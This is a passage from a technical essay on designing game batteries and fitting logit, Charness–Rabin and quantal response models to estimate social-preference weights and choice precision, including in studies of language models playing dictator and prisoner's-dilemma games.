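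A model that always splits the pot equally gives the opposite bound. An equal split beats every smaller gift if β is at least 1/2, and it beats every larger gift if α is at least −1/2. The second condition holds for anyone who does not enjoy having less than the other player, so equal splits can't be used to estimate the strength of envy.

Varying the price can make such bounds narrow. If a model that is ahead always gives at a price of 1/2 and never gives at 3/4, its switching price, ρ/(1 − ρ), lies between those two values, so ρ is between 0.33 and 0.43. Finding this range doesn't require knowing λ, and testing prices between 1/2 and 3/4 narrows it further. Deterministic answers are therefore a much smaller problem when the model switches within the battery. If it never switches, the bound stays open on one side. This also happens when no payoff on offer can outweigh a rule.

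A Bayesian fit always returns an estimate, but when the choices only place bounds on a weight, the prior determines where the estimate falls within them. For example, if a model always splits equally, the prior on β is uniform between 0 and 1, and the precision is high, then the posterior is nearly uniform between 1/2 and 1, with a median of about 0.75. The choices support only the lower bound of 1/2, so the median depends on the prior. Under the uniform prior that Abels and colleagues put on their weights, the median value of a unit of environmental benefit is exactly one token of money, so estimates will drift towards that value where choices are uninformative.

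### When the utility function is wrong

So far, some set of weights has reproduced the true choice probabilities. If none does, the estimates still settle down as the data grow, but they settle on what statisticians call pseudo-true values. These are the values that bring the predicted probabilities as close as possible to the true ones. Maximum likelihood measures closeness by the average over menus of

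P ln(P/p) + (1 − P) ln[(1 − P)/(1 − p)],

where P is the true probability of B and *p* is the predicted one. Menus with more samples count for more in this average, so the pseudo-true values depend on the mix of menus.

Suppose a chooser has ρ = 0.4, σ = 0 and λ = 1, and every menu offers the chance to give up 1 so that the other person gains 3. The chooser helps 65 percent of the time when ahead and 27 percent of the time when behind. A researcher who knows λ but fits a single weight for both positions will get these results with unlimited data:

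| Share of samples in which the chooser is ahead | Estimated weight |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.21 |
| 80% | 0.32 |

Each estimate would have a tiny standard error but would depend on the battery of games as well as the model, so two laboratories using different batteries would report different weights for the same model. Comparing estimates from different parts of a battery can reveal that the utility function is wrong, because a correct one should give the same weights in each part, apart from sampling noise.

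The way researchers code a menu can have the same effect. Some of the environmental menus that Abels and colleagues used have no second person. Recording the missing person's payoff as zero would have made the chooser's concern for others change the value of its own money on those menus. The researchers instead dropped the social terms there.

The rule for noise can also be wrong. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, estimated risk aversion from the same 253 people's choices in two ways. The estimate was 0.66 when they added noise to the utility of each option, as the logit rule does, and 0.75 when they added it to the risk-aversion parameter itself. For the most risk-averse participants, the two estimates were 1.46 and 1.87.

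### When a stronger preference looks weaker

Apesteguia and Ballester trace this gap to a flaw in many models that add noise to utility. In their example, a person chooses between $5 for certain and a gamble that pays $1 with probability 0.9 and $60 with probability 0.1. The utility of an amount m is m^(1 − ω)/(1 − ω), a standard function in which a higher ω means more risk aversion. A more risk-averse person should be less likely to take the gamble, but the logit rule with λ = 1 does not always predict this.

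| Risk aversion ω | Probability of taking the gamble |
|---|---|
| 0 | 87% |
| 0.32 | 33% |
| 0.75 | 22% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 5 | 44% |

Beyond 0.75 the probability rises again, because both utilities shrink towards zero and so does the difference between them. A person who takes the gamble a third of the time could have an ω of 0.32 or 2. No value of ω fits someone who takes it only 10 percent of the time. The closest is 0.75, so that is the highest estimate this pair can give for such a person.

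Under the logit rule, increasing a parameter always moves the choice probability in the same direction only if it always moves the difference in utility in the same direction. Charness–Rabin weights meet this condition because when ρ rises by 0.1, the difference in utility changes by 0.1 × Δa, whatever value ρ started from. Buchanan and Foster chose a utility function that is linear in risk aversion for the same reason.

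The CES function can fail the test. Take a chooser with equal weights on both people, choosing between 4/20 and 5/10, again with λ = 1. As the curvature c falls from 1, the chooser cares more about equality and becomes less likely to pick 4/20, until the probability reaches a minimum of about 25 percent near c = −5. As c falls further, the probability rises back to 27 percent, the same as at c = −2.8. The same choice probability can therefore reflect either a fairly strong concern for equality or an absolute one. Comparing an unequal option with an exactly equal split avoids the problem, since the utility of the equal split does not depend on c.

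Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, accept much of this criticism but argue that part of it goes too far, because it is not clear that every pair of options should meet the requirement. They also show that some models already in use satisfy a relaxed version of the requirement. One of these models adds noise to a gamble's certainty equivalent (the sure amount that is as good as the gamble) instead of to its utility.

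### Testing the method on simulated choosers

A researcher can test all of this at once by simulating choosers with known weights, a method called parameter recovery. The researcher computes each simulated chooser's choice probabilities on the planned menus, draws as many answers as the experiment will collect, and fits the model to them. Repeating this for many sets of weights shows whether the estimates are close to the true weights.

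Running each fit from several very different starting values shows when the rank condition fails. Fits to the ordinary dictator game would end at different combinations of guilt, envy and precision, all with the same likelihood. Adding a second price of giving should make them end at the same combination.

Recovery also shows how precisely the parameters can be estimated from the available data, which the rank condition does not. The three Charness–Rabin menus above determine λ, ρ and σ, but with 100 answers to each, the standard errors would be roughly 1.1, 0.10 and 0.03, which is very imprecise for a λ of 2. Helzner found an extreme case in simulated choices under uncertainty. Adding gambles with known probabilities made the choosers' utilities identified in principle, but with the same total number of choices, it narrowed the intervals for those utilities by less than 1 percent.

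Buchanan and Foster did something similar with a real language model, Llama 3.1 (8B). Besides training it to have a chosen risk aversion, they trained three versions with target precisions of 1, 2 and 4, and recovered 1.001, 2.003 and 3.991. This shows that the estimator works when the model follows the fitted function. Because they trained the model on that same function, they could not test what happens when the function is wrong.

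To test how the estimate behaves when the model's assumptions are wrong, the researcher has to simulate choosers that break them. The researcher can give these choosers a label bias, occasional lapses or a different weight when they are behind, and then fit the simpler function that leaves these out. In the single-weight example, such a simulation would show the estimate moving from 0.09 to 0.32 as the mix of menus changes, before anyone had queried a language model.

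## How many games are needed, and which ones?

The minimum number of menus depends only on the number of unknowns. Three two-option menus with independent rows are enough to estimate λ, ρ and σ. The accuracy of the estimates depends on how many answers the researcher collects and how close the chooser is to being indifferent between each menu's options.

### Thresholds for a chooser who makes no mistakes

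Suppose a chooser always takes the option with the higher utility and has more than the other person. Giving away one token costs the chooser 1 − β in utility. If the other person receives m tokens in return, the chooser gains βm. The chooser therefore gives when βm exceeds 1 − β, which happens when β is above 1/(1 + m). (With two players, guilt β is the same weight as ρ.)

Each multiplier m thus tests whether β is above one threshold. Multipliers of 4, 3/2, 2/3 and 1/4 give thresholds of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, so the four answers place β in an interval 0.2 wide. In general, K evenly spaced thresholds between 0 and 1 place β in an interval of width 1/(K + 1).

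A researcher who picks each question after seeing the previous answer can halve the remaining interval every time. For a chooser with β = 0.3, the first four questions go like this:

| Multiplier m | Threshold | Answer | β lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Keep | 0 and 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | Give | 0.25 and 0.5 |
| 5/3 | 0.375 | Keep | 0.25 and 0.375 |
| 2.2 | 0.3125 | Keep | 0.25 and 0.3125 |

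K adaptive questions narrow β to an interval of width 2⁻ᴷ. A width of 0.01 takes 99 fixed thresholds but only 7 adaptive questions.

Estimating the weight σ requires separate questions in which the chooser gets less than the other player. Rudolf Kerschbamer's Equality Equivalence Test, which Abels and colleagues include in their battery, has one list of five choices for when the chooser is behind and another list of five for when the chooser is ahead.

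Even spacing makes sense only if every value of β is equally plausible. The four fixed multipliers above could not distinguish a selfish chooser from one with a β of 0.13, since both would never give. Bruhin and colleagues wanted to make that distinction, so they concentrated their thresholds around zero. They built 39 dictator menus in three sets of 13. In one set the chooser is ahead under both options, in another the chooser is behind under both, and in the third the chooser is ahead under one option and behind under the other. The thresholds run from −3 to 1, and in simulations the menus reliably separated selfishness from moderate altruism.

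### What one answer is worth when choices are noisy

With a noisy chooser, one answer no longer shows for certain which side of a threshold the weight is on. An answer is more informative when it is harder to predict. If the chooser picks B with probability p, then n answers give Fisher information np(1 − p) about the log-odds of picking B, so the standard error of the log-odds is 1/√(np(1 − p)).

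| Probability of B | Information in 100 answers | Standard error of the log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 16 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.33 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| 99.9% | 0.10 | 3.2 |

If a model chooses B 99 percent of the time, 100 answers give about as much information about the log-odds as four answers from a model that chooses B half the time. There is also a 37 percent chance that all 100 answers will be B, in which case the estimated log-odds are infinite.

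To get from the log-odds to the weights, let d be the column of differences between the two options on a menu (own payoff, other's payoff and rule, for example). The information about the coefficients is the matrix

n p(1 − p) dd′,

where dd′ contains the product of every pair of entries in d. The matrices for different menus add up, and the inverse of their sum gives the approximate variances of the estimates. The matrix for a single menu has rank one, so a million repeats of that menu would still measure only one combination of the coefficients.

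Repeating a menu adds even less information when the answers to it share an error. If answers to the same menu have a correlation of 0.1, 100 answers to one menu give about as much information as 9 independent answers, while ten answers to each of ten menus give about as much as 53.

Menus near indifference are therefore usually the best ones to sample next, but a battery can't consist only of menus at exact indifference. An indifferent chooser picks each option half the time whatever the precision λ, so those menus alone can't determine λ. Suppose a researcher varies only the cost of giving and wants to estimate both λ and the switching point. The D-optimal design, which maximises the determinant of the information matrix, splits the answers between a menu where the chooser gives 82 percent of the time and one where the chooser gives 18 percent of the time.

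### A worked battery for self, others and one rule

The battery below estimates the weight on the other person's payoff, the weight on one rule, and λ. The rule is a sentence in the prompt stating that the group has agreed on one of the options. The weight on the chooser's own payoff is fixed at 1, so the other two weights give the value, in the chooser's own tokens, of one token to the other person and of following the rule. The chooser gets more than the other person under every option, so a separate σ is not needed.

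The probabilities are for a chooser with λ = 1, a weight of 0.4 on the other person's payoff (ρ = 0.29) and a rule weight of 2 tokens.

| A (chooser / other) | B (chooser / other) | Rule favours | Δx | Δy | Δr | P(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 / 6 | 19 / 10 | neither | −1 | 4 | 0 | 65% |
| 20 / 6 | 18 / 10 | neither | −2 | 4 | 0 | 40% |
| 20 / 6 | 18 / 6 | B | −2 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 20 / 6 | 17 / 6 | B | −3 | 0 | 1 | 27% |
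| 20 / 6 | 16 / 10 | B | −4 | 4 | 1 | 40% |
| 20 / 10 | 19 / 6 | B | −1 | −4 | 1 | 35% |
| 18 / 6 | 20 / 6 | neither | 2 | 0 | 0 | 88% |

The rows (−1, 4, 0), (−2, 0, 1) and (2, 0, 0) have a determinant of 8, so they are independent. The matrix therefore has rank 3, and the menus determine all three unknowns. Following the rule helps the other person on one menu and hurts them on another, so the weight on the rule can be distinguished from the weight on the other person.

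The chooser answers each menu 100 times, 50 with the options labelled as shown and 50 with the labels swapped. Swapping lets the researcher estimate a bias towards a letter, but the bias still makes the answers less informative. If the chooser favoured the letter B by 3 logits, the menu in the first row would need about four and a half times as many answers for the same accuracy.

Without a label bias, the information matrix implies standard errors of 0.12 for λ, 0.026 for the weight on the other person and 0.12 tokens for the rule weight. Removing the last menu, where only the chooser's own payoff differs, would raise the standard error of λ to 0.21. In Helzner's simulations, however, adding a different kind of question, gambles with known probabilities, improved the estimate of precision no more than adding the same number of ordinary questions did.

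These standard errors are large-sample approximations, so the researcher should check them with a parameter-recovery simulation. This means generating perhaps 1,000 data sets from the probabilities in the table and fitting the model to each one. The standard deviation of each parameter's fitted values is the standard error to expect.

Using seven menus instead of three makes it possible to test whether the utility function is wrong. Three unknowns can fit any three observed shares exactly, but seven menus leave four shares that the fitted model could fail to match. The extra menus improve precision only slightly. Spreading the same 700 answers over only the three menus used in the rank check would give standard errors of 0.10, 0.037 and 0.13.

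The larger problem is that the researcher must guess in advance where the chooser will be indifferent. If the weight on the other person were 1.5 instead of 0.4, the chooser would give the same answer at least 98 percent of the time on every menu where the other person's payoff varies, and the standard error of that weight would rise from 0.026 to 0.19.

### Letting the answers choose the next question

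One remedy is to run a pilot that presents each of a wide range of menus about 20 times, and to fit rough weights to the choices. The researcher then uses the remaining trials on menus where those weights predict the model will be nearly indifferent between the options.

A fully adaptive design updates after every answer, but simple halving is unreliable when the chooser makes mistakes. If 5 percent of answers are wrong, seven halvings have a 30 percent chance of including at least one mistake, and any mistake makes the final interval exclude the true value. With a language model, the researcher can ask each question 25 times and take the majority answer. If the model picks its preferred option 70 percent of the time, the majority will be correct about 98 percent of the time.

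In *Loss Attitudes in the U.S. Population*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2018) measured how people respond to risk and losses using a method that allows for mistakes, which they call dynamically optimised sequential experimentation (DOSE). It starts with a prior over a grid of parameter values. Before each question, a program computes how much each available question is expected to change those probabilities, and asks the one with the largest expected change. It then updates the probabilities with Bayes's rule and repeats the process.

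If parameter set k has probability pₖ and implies that answer a to question Q has probability lₖ(a), the expected information from Q is

Σₖ Σₐ pₖ lₖ(a) log[lₖ(a) / Σⱼ pⱼ lⱼ(a)].

The fraction compares the probability of an answer under one parameter set with its average probability under all of them. If each answer has the same probability under every parameter set, the fraction is 1 and the question provides no information about the parameters.

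Suppose ρ is equally likely to be 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5, λ is 4, and the chooser decides whether to give away one token.

| Multiplier m | P(give) if ρ = 0.1 | if ρ = 0.3 | if ρ = 0.5 | Expected information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 17% | 50% | 0.16 |
| 7/3 | 6% | 50% | 94% | 0.44 |
| 9 | 50% | 99.97% | nearly 100% | 0.32 |

DOSE would select the question with a multiplier of 7/3. If the chooser gives, the probabilities of the three values become 4, 33 and 62 percent. Halving would have ruled out 0.1, whereas DOSE can return to it if later answers support it.

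Chapman and colleagues tested the method on the recorded answers of 120 students, who had each answered 140 questions about gambles. The program chose the order in which to reveal the answers. After 20 questions, its estimates were on average about 12 percent away from those based on all 140. With a random order they were 21 to 22 percent away, and it took about 50 random questions to match 20 chosen ones. In a separate test on 10,000 simulated people, DOSE estimates were at least twice as close to the truth as those from two standard methods. A later paper, *Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters*, also reports that the estimates were more stable over time in a survey of 2,000 Americans.

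These gains are for estimates of people's attitudes to risk, so a researcher would have to simulate the gain for social weights. Adaptive questioning is also less useful for a language model, which can answer thousands of questions, than it was for Chapman and colleagues, who could ask only ten per survey module. But asking fewer questions may still matter for models that write long reasoning before each choice.

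A person could in principle answer dishonestly to get more profitable questions later, though Chapman and colleagues consider this a minor concern in practice. This difficulty does not arise with a language model that is given each question in a fresh conversation, because it has no access to its earlier answers.

The main drawback is that different models face different questions. If the utility function is wrong, two models could receive different weights partly because of the questions the program chose for them. Giving every model the same fixed set of menus first, and adding adaptive questions afterwards, would avoid this. Chapman and colleagues also note that their information criterion works well for estimating parameters but may be less efficient for choosing between rival utility functions.

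### How large real batteries are

The table compares batteries from earlier sections with one by the economists Boris van Leeuwen and Ingela Alger, who estimated both social preferences and the weight people put on acting as they would want everyone to act.

| Battery | Size | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Charness and Rabin | 29 games | Payoffs, number of players, the other player's earlier move |
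| Andreoni and Miller | 8 budgets, or 11 for some students | Price of giving, number of tokens |
| Fisman and colleagues | 50 budgets per person | Price of giving, size of the budget |
| Bruhin and colleagues | 39 two-option dictator menus | Price of changing the other's payoff, who is ahead |
| van Leeuwen and Alger | 18 scenarios | Payoffs in small two-player games |
| Abels and colleagues, choice tests | 220 menus in 15 tests | Payoffs to self, another person and the environment |
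| Abels and colleagues, games | 500 scenarios for each of three games | Payoffs, number of rounds, the partner's behaviour |

The studies differ in size because they had different aims. The 1,697 decisions that Charness and Rabin collected were enough for group averages. Bruhin and colleagues used each of their 39 menus three times in a session (once alone, once after a kind act and once after an unkind one), which made 117 choices per person. Abels and colleagues adapted the 39 menus for language models as one of their 15 tests.

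Abels and colleagues need more data for their games because each fit has eight free parameters, including several for planning and habit. The possible settings of their public goods game combine into about 3.7 million scenarios, and they drew 500 of these at random. In three eighths of the possible settings, contributing harms the environment, so concern for the partner and concern for the environment favour different choices.

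They ran 400 of the 500 scenarios once and the other 100 ten times, for a total of 1,400 plays per game for each combination of model and instructions. Running most scenarios only once covers more trade-offs. The repeats show how much a model's choices vary when the prompt stays the same, which helps to estimate precision and lapses. The repeats can also be used to compare the observed share of each choice in a scenario with the share that the fitted model predicts.

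### Which payoffs to include

Even a large battery of games may fail to separate two motives if the payoffs never set them against each other. Charness and Rabin designed their games because they saw this problem in earlier ones, such as the ultimatum game, where rejecting an offer can express either inequality aversion or revenge. They added menus on which players could increase inequality by lowering someone else's payoff, with no gain to themselves. Players lowered the other person's payoff more often on these menus than on menus where doing so reduced inequality.

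In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) similarly require that, in games that measure how many steps ahead a player reasons, each number of steps leads to a different action. They show that a negotiation game from an earlier study fails this test because a player who reasons two steps ahead makes the same proposal as one who doesn't reason about the opponent.

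They also warn that language models have probably seen the standard games in training. In other work they cite, models kept playing the well-known strategy after researchers changed the payoffs so that it was no longer the best. Zhang and Sarkar therefore altered the range of actions and the bonuses in a familiar number-choosing game so that the published solution no longer applied.

Dictator menus are easy to disguise in a similar way. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number and adding the same amount to each leaves the Charness–Rabin threshold unchanged. For example, the choice between 700/200 and 600/600 can become one between 800/250 and 690/690. In both versions, the chooser gives up one unit for every four the other person gains. If a model chooses very differently on the two, it may be recalling the published example, or the linear utility function may be wrong.

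### Wordings are a sample too

More answers reduce sampling noise, and more menus make the estimates depend less on particular payoffs, but only more wordings reduce the error from how the prompt describes the game.

The battery in the worked example has seven menus with two label orders each, which makes 14 versions. Each version gets 50 answers, which can come from one wording or from many. Suppose the weight on the other person varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 0.1.

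| Wordings | Answers per version and wording | Total answers | Standard error of the weight on the other person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 700 | 0.103 |
| 10 | 5 | 700 | 0.041 |
| 50 | 1 | 700 | 0.030 |

By the same reasoning, the 500 scenarios that Abels and colleagues use in each game cover a wide range of payoffs but count as a single wording.

Every wording should appear with every menu. If each menu had its own wording, a phrase that made the model more generous would look like an effect of that menu's payoffs. It is also useful to repeat each menu a few times in each wording, because with only one answer per menu the researcher could not estimate separate weights for each wording and see which phrases change them.

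## What changes when payoffs depend on another player?

In a dictator menu, each option leads to known payoffs. When the other player also moves, an option's payoffs depend on that move, so the chooser has to form an expectation about it. The researcher cannot observe this expectation and has to assume or measure it before estimating the weights from choices.

### Three reasons to cooperate

Take the prisoner's dilemma from the start, in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Let w be the weight on the partner's payoff, and q the probability the chooser assigns to the partner cooperating. Then

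- U(cooperate) = 3q + 5w(1 − q)
- U(defect) = 5(1 − w)q + (1 − q)

The difference is 5w − 1 − q, so the chooser cooperates if w is greater than (1 + q)/5. The three choosers below all cooperate with a partner who actually cooperates 80 percent of the time.

| Reason | w | What the chooser expects | U(cooperate) | U(defect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for the partner | 0.45 | Partner cooperates with probability 0.8 | 2.85 | 2.40 |
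| Expected reciprocity | 0 | Partner matches the chooser's move with probability 0.8 | 2.40 | 1.80 |
| Mistaken belief | 0.30 | Partner cooperates with probability 0.2 | 1.80 | 1.50 |

The chooser in the last row would defect if it held a correct belief. The selfish chooser in the middle row cooperates because it expects the other player to match its move, and it would do so at any matching probability above 5/7. In a repeated game, this is ordinary self-interest, since defecting now can lead the partner to defect later.

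Playing only once does not rule this motive out for language models. *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models* (Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea, 2026) describes work by Meulemans and colleagues in which AI agents cooperated with similar agents in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Meulemans and colleagues explain that when such an agent considers a move, it also changes its prediction of what a similar agent will do.

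Suppose a model cooperates in 70 percent of samples and the researcher knows that λ = 2. The inferred weight is 0.28 if the model is certain its partner will defect, 0.38 if it thinks defection and cooperation are equally likely, and 0.48 if it is certain its partner will cooperate. More samples would not narrow this range. The inferred weight rises with expected cooperation because the model gives up more when it helps a cooperator. Cooperating with a defector lowers the model's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 4, while cooperating with a cooperator lowers the model's payoff by 2 and raises the partner's by 3.

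The chooser's belief also determines which weight the game measures. If concern for the partner depends on who is ahead, w in the formula becomes ρq + σ(1 − q). A chooser who expects cooperation reveals ρ, and one who expects defection reveals σ.

### Removing the belief, or measuring it

Some payoffs make the belief irrelevant. If the four payoffs are 4, 3, 2 and 1 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating lowers the chooser's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2, whatever the partner does. The difference in utility is then 3w − 1 for every q. This holds only if ρ and σ are equal and the chooser does not expect its partner to match its move.

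Another solution is to let the partner move first and show the chooser the result. In the original game, the log-odds of cooperating are then λ(5ρ − 2) after cooperation and λ(5σ − 1) after defection. But the partner has done something kind or unkind, so the estimates of ρ and σ include reciprocity. Bruhin and colleagues separated reciprocity from the weight people otherwise give the other player by presenting the same menus with and without an earlier act by that player.

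A researcher can also program the other player and tell the model how that player behaves. Zhang and Sarkar did this by either describing the player's level of reasoning in words or listing 30 of its past choices. The model has to estimate a probability from a phrase such as "a basic strategic thinker", whereas a list of choices provides a frequency.

Some evidence suggests that models use information about another player's beliefs when they get it. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) had models play hide-and-seek with two hiding places against programs whose beliefs were known exactly. When GPT-5.4 was told what the program actually believed GPT-5.4 would do, the share of its choices that matched the best move rose from 66.7 to 96.3 percent. The test covered only 54 decisions in each condition.

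Asking the model for its beliefs was less reliable. In a larger test without this help, GPT-5.4's reports of what the program believed had about twice the mean squared error of always answering 50 percent (0.027 versus 0.013). The weights can still be estimated from inaccurate reports if the model acts on the beliefs it reports. But Ferraz and colleagues cite work by Sobotka and colleagues in which beliefs decoded from models' internal activity were sometimes more accurate than the stated ones, and these decoded beliefs had only a weak, inconsistent influence on what the models did.

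Asking a model what it expects its opponent to do can also change the model's own move. Xie and colleagues compared models that gave only a move with models that first described the opponent's strategy and predicted its next move. In matches of 50 rounds, each worth one point, answering these questions first raised GPT-5.4's score as hider by 9 points. It lowered Qwen2.5-32B's score by 27 points as seeker and 32 as hider against a program that repeats winning moves and changes losing ones. Asking about beliefs in a separate conversation would not affect the move, but the model might then report a belief that it does not hold while playing.

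### Letting equilibrium supply the belief

Quantal response equilibrium (QRE), which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, replaces the unknown belief with the assumption that each player correctly expects the others' choice probabilities. In its logit form, each player applies the logit choice rule to the expected utility of each move, given the other players' probabilities. Those probabilities come from the same rule, so the equations for all players must hold at once.

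Suppose two identical players in the original prisoner's dilemma have w = 0.4 and λ = 2. The probability of cooperation must then satisfy

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(1 − q))).

Inserting a guess of 50 percent into the right-hand side gives 73 percent. Inserting 73 percent gives 63, and repeating the step gives 68, then 66, where the values settle. If both players instead respond noisily to a fixed belief that the other cooperates half the time, the calculation stops after the first step, and they cooperate 73 percent of the time.

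Assuming equilibrium play determines the belief about the other player, but it does not separate the weight w from the precision λ. A cooperation rate of 66 percent also fits w = 0.35 with λ = 10, so the researcher still needs games with different payoffs to estimate them separately.

Repeated substitution can also fail. At w = 0.4 and λ = 10, the solution is 84 percent, but the procedure ends up alternating between 52 and 99 percent. In *Computing Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Bland recommends a predictor-corrector algorithm instead. It starts at λ = 0, where every move is equally likely, and follows the curve of solutions in small steps. Some games have several equilibria at the same λ, some of them on separate curves that the algorithm never reaches.

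In *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*, a guide to fitting QRE, Bland and Turocy (2024; journal version 2026) compare this method with a popular shortcut. The shortcut calculates expected payoffs from the observed frequencies of play, then fits an ordinary logit response. Both methods give the same answer if play is exactly a QRE, but they can give completely different answers if it isn't.

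Their example is a game in which the row player chooses Up or Down and the column player chooses Left or Right. Row gets 4 at Up–Left and 1 at Down–Right, and column gets 1 in the other two cells. At λ = 2.14, the QRE has row playing Up with probability 5/7 and column playing Left with probability 2/7. To check this, Up is worth 4 × 2/7 = 8/7 and Down is worth 5/7. The gap of 3/7 times λ is 0.92, which gives odds of 5 to 2. (If both players instead expected even odds, row would play Up 96 percent of the time and column would play Left half the time.)

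The table shows fits to people's choices in this game, which Jack Ochs collected. The λ values refer to rescaled payoffs.

| Periods | Up | Left | λ from solving the equilibrium | λ from the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 53% | 37% | 1.86 | 1.01 |
| 17–32 | 57% | 39% | 1.57 | 1.52 |
| 33–48 | 61% | 30% | 3.31 | 3.34 |
| 49–52 | 45.5% | 28.5% | infinite | 0 |

In the last four periods, play was close to the Nash equilibrium, in which nobody makes mistakes and the frequencies are 50 and 20 percent. The equilibrium method therefore estimates perfect precision. But more than half the time, each player chose the move that was less profitable given what the other was doing, so the shortcut estimates pure randomness.

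The shortcut is harmless when a language model plays a scripted partner whose choice probabilities are known, because there is no equilibrium to solve for. When two models play each other, the method used can determine whether their choices look precise or random.

### Can noise explain any choices?

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that quantal response equilibrium (QRE) can fit any choice frequencies in any single game, provided every move has a positive probability and the researcher may choose the distribution of the errors. This still holds if the researcher assumes either that the errors are independent across moves or that they have the same distribution for each move, but not both.

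Their construction applies easily to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two selfish players cooperate 90 percent of the time. Given that frequency, cooperating is worth 1.9 less than defecting. Now add to the value of cooperating an error that equals +2.5 with probability 0.9 and −22.5 with probability 0.1. The error averages zero, but it makes cooperation look better 90 percent of the time, so a model with no concern for the partner fits the data perfectly.

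The logit form excludes this explanation, because a selfish logit player never cooperates more than half the time in this game. Distinguishing concern from error therefore depends on the assumption about errors. Haile and colleagues argue that a good fit in one game is uninformative unless the assumptions about errors rule out some behavior, though they do not reject QRE on these grounds.

Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Palfrey replied to an early draft with "regular" QRE, which restricts how choices respond to payoffs without specifying the errors. It has four conditions:

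- Every move has a positive probability.
- Probabilities change smoothly with expected payoffs.
- Raising the expected payoff of one move, with the others fixed, makes that move more likely.
- A move with a higher expected payoff is more likely than one with a lower expected payoff.

Replacing payoffs with utilities in the last condition gives a lower bound on the social weight w. Players who cooperate 90 percent of the time must prefer cooperating, so 5w − 1.9 is at least zero and w is at least 0.38. This bound does not depend on λ or the logit formula, but it assumes that players have correct beliefs and do not expect the other player's move to match their own.

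Changing the payoffs provides another test of the selfish explanation, if the distribution of errors stays the same across games. With payoffs of 7, 4, 3 and 0, defecting always earns 3 more than cooperating. The error of +2.5 is too small to reverse that advantage, so selfish players would never cooperate. If the players still cooperate, the selfish explanation is wrong.

The assumption of constant errors can be wrong. Haile and colleagues cite a formal test by Goeree, Holt and Palfrey that rejected it, and note that many papers estimate a new λ for each set of payoffs. Buchanan and Foster's precision estimates for language models also changed with the menus. If λ can change freely from game to game, comparing games tests little.

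### What a selfish model does to λ

Most studies that fit QRE or levels of reasoning to language models count only the model's own payoff. If the model also gives weight to its opponent's payoff, the estimate of λ will include the effect of that weight. Suppose that whenever a move raises the chooser's expected payoff by 1, it changes the opponent's by k. A chooser with weight w on the opponent's payoff and precision λ then behaves like a selfish one with precision λ(1 − w + wk). The table applies this to a chooser with w = 0.3 and λ = 2.

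| Effect of the chooser's gain on the opponent | k | λ under the selfish model |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent gains the same amount | 1 | 2.0 |
| No effect | 0 | 1.4 |
| Opponent loses the same amount | −1 | 0.8 |
| Opponent loses three times as much | −3 | 0 |

The formula gives −0.4 in the last row, so a fit that requires λ to be positive returns zero. A chooser with constant weights and precision would therefore look rational in a coordination game and random in a social dilemma.

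The broadest of these studies, *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory* by Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), tested 22 models in 13 one-shot games with truncated QRE. This variant comes from *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies* by Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer. In it, players systematically underestimate how strongly others respond to payoffs. Players at level 0 choose at random, and those at level k respond to players at lower levels with precision γk. The levels follow a Poisson distribution with mean τ.

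Jia and colleagues estimated τ and γ separately for each game and interpreted τ as reasoning capability. GPT-o1, GPT-o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored highest in most games, and asking language models to reason step by step helped only some of them. In a prisoner's dilemma, no reasoning level in their model cooperates more than half the time, so a language model that usually cooperates out of concern for its partner would get the same estimate as one that chooses at random.

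Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) obtained this result with real data in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*. They were correcting their own March 2026 paper, which had presented λ as a measure of strategic sophistication. In a 15-round prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used above, six models cooperated in roughly 85 to 99.5 percent of rounds, and the fitted λ was zero for all six. The utility index included some benefit from future cooperation but not the partner's payoff. A λ of zero means that, on average, the moves the models chose scored no better on this index than the moves they rejected.

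If we treat each round as a separate game and assume correct beliefs, 95 percent cooperation fits a social weight of w = 0.51 with λ = 5. Expected reciprocity could also explain the cooperation, because the rounds were repeated and the models did not know when the game would end.

The only positive λ in the original results for this game, 1.10 for Kimi K2, came from a software fault. The model used up its token limit on hidden reasoning and returned an empty answer in 78 percent of rounds, and the program recorded each one as a defection. These empty answers looked like rational play when measured against selfish payoffs.

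Pechon-Elkins and Chun also estimated λ from a bluffing game. Each player privately receives a number from 1 to 6, claims a number at least that high and may challenge the other's claim. The estimates ranged from 0.53 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.11 for GPT-4o-mini. But the calculation used fixed rules for updating beliefs, and its payoff formula didn't match the payoffs in the game the models had played.

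Pechon-Elkins and Chun then tested whether the fits could predict new decisions about whether to bluff with a low number. For GPT-4o-mini, QRE gave the actual choices a typical probability of 50 percent, the same as a coin flip, while a constant bluffing rate gave them 70 percent. The constant rate did at least as well as QRE for every model with reliable data, so they now treat λ as a summary that depends on the payoffs, not as a measure of rationality.

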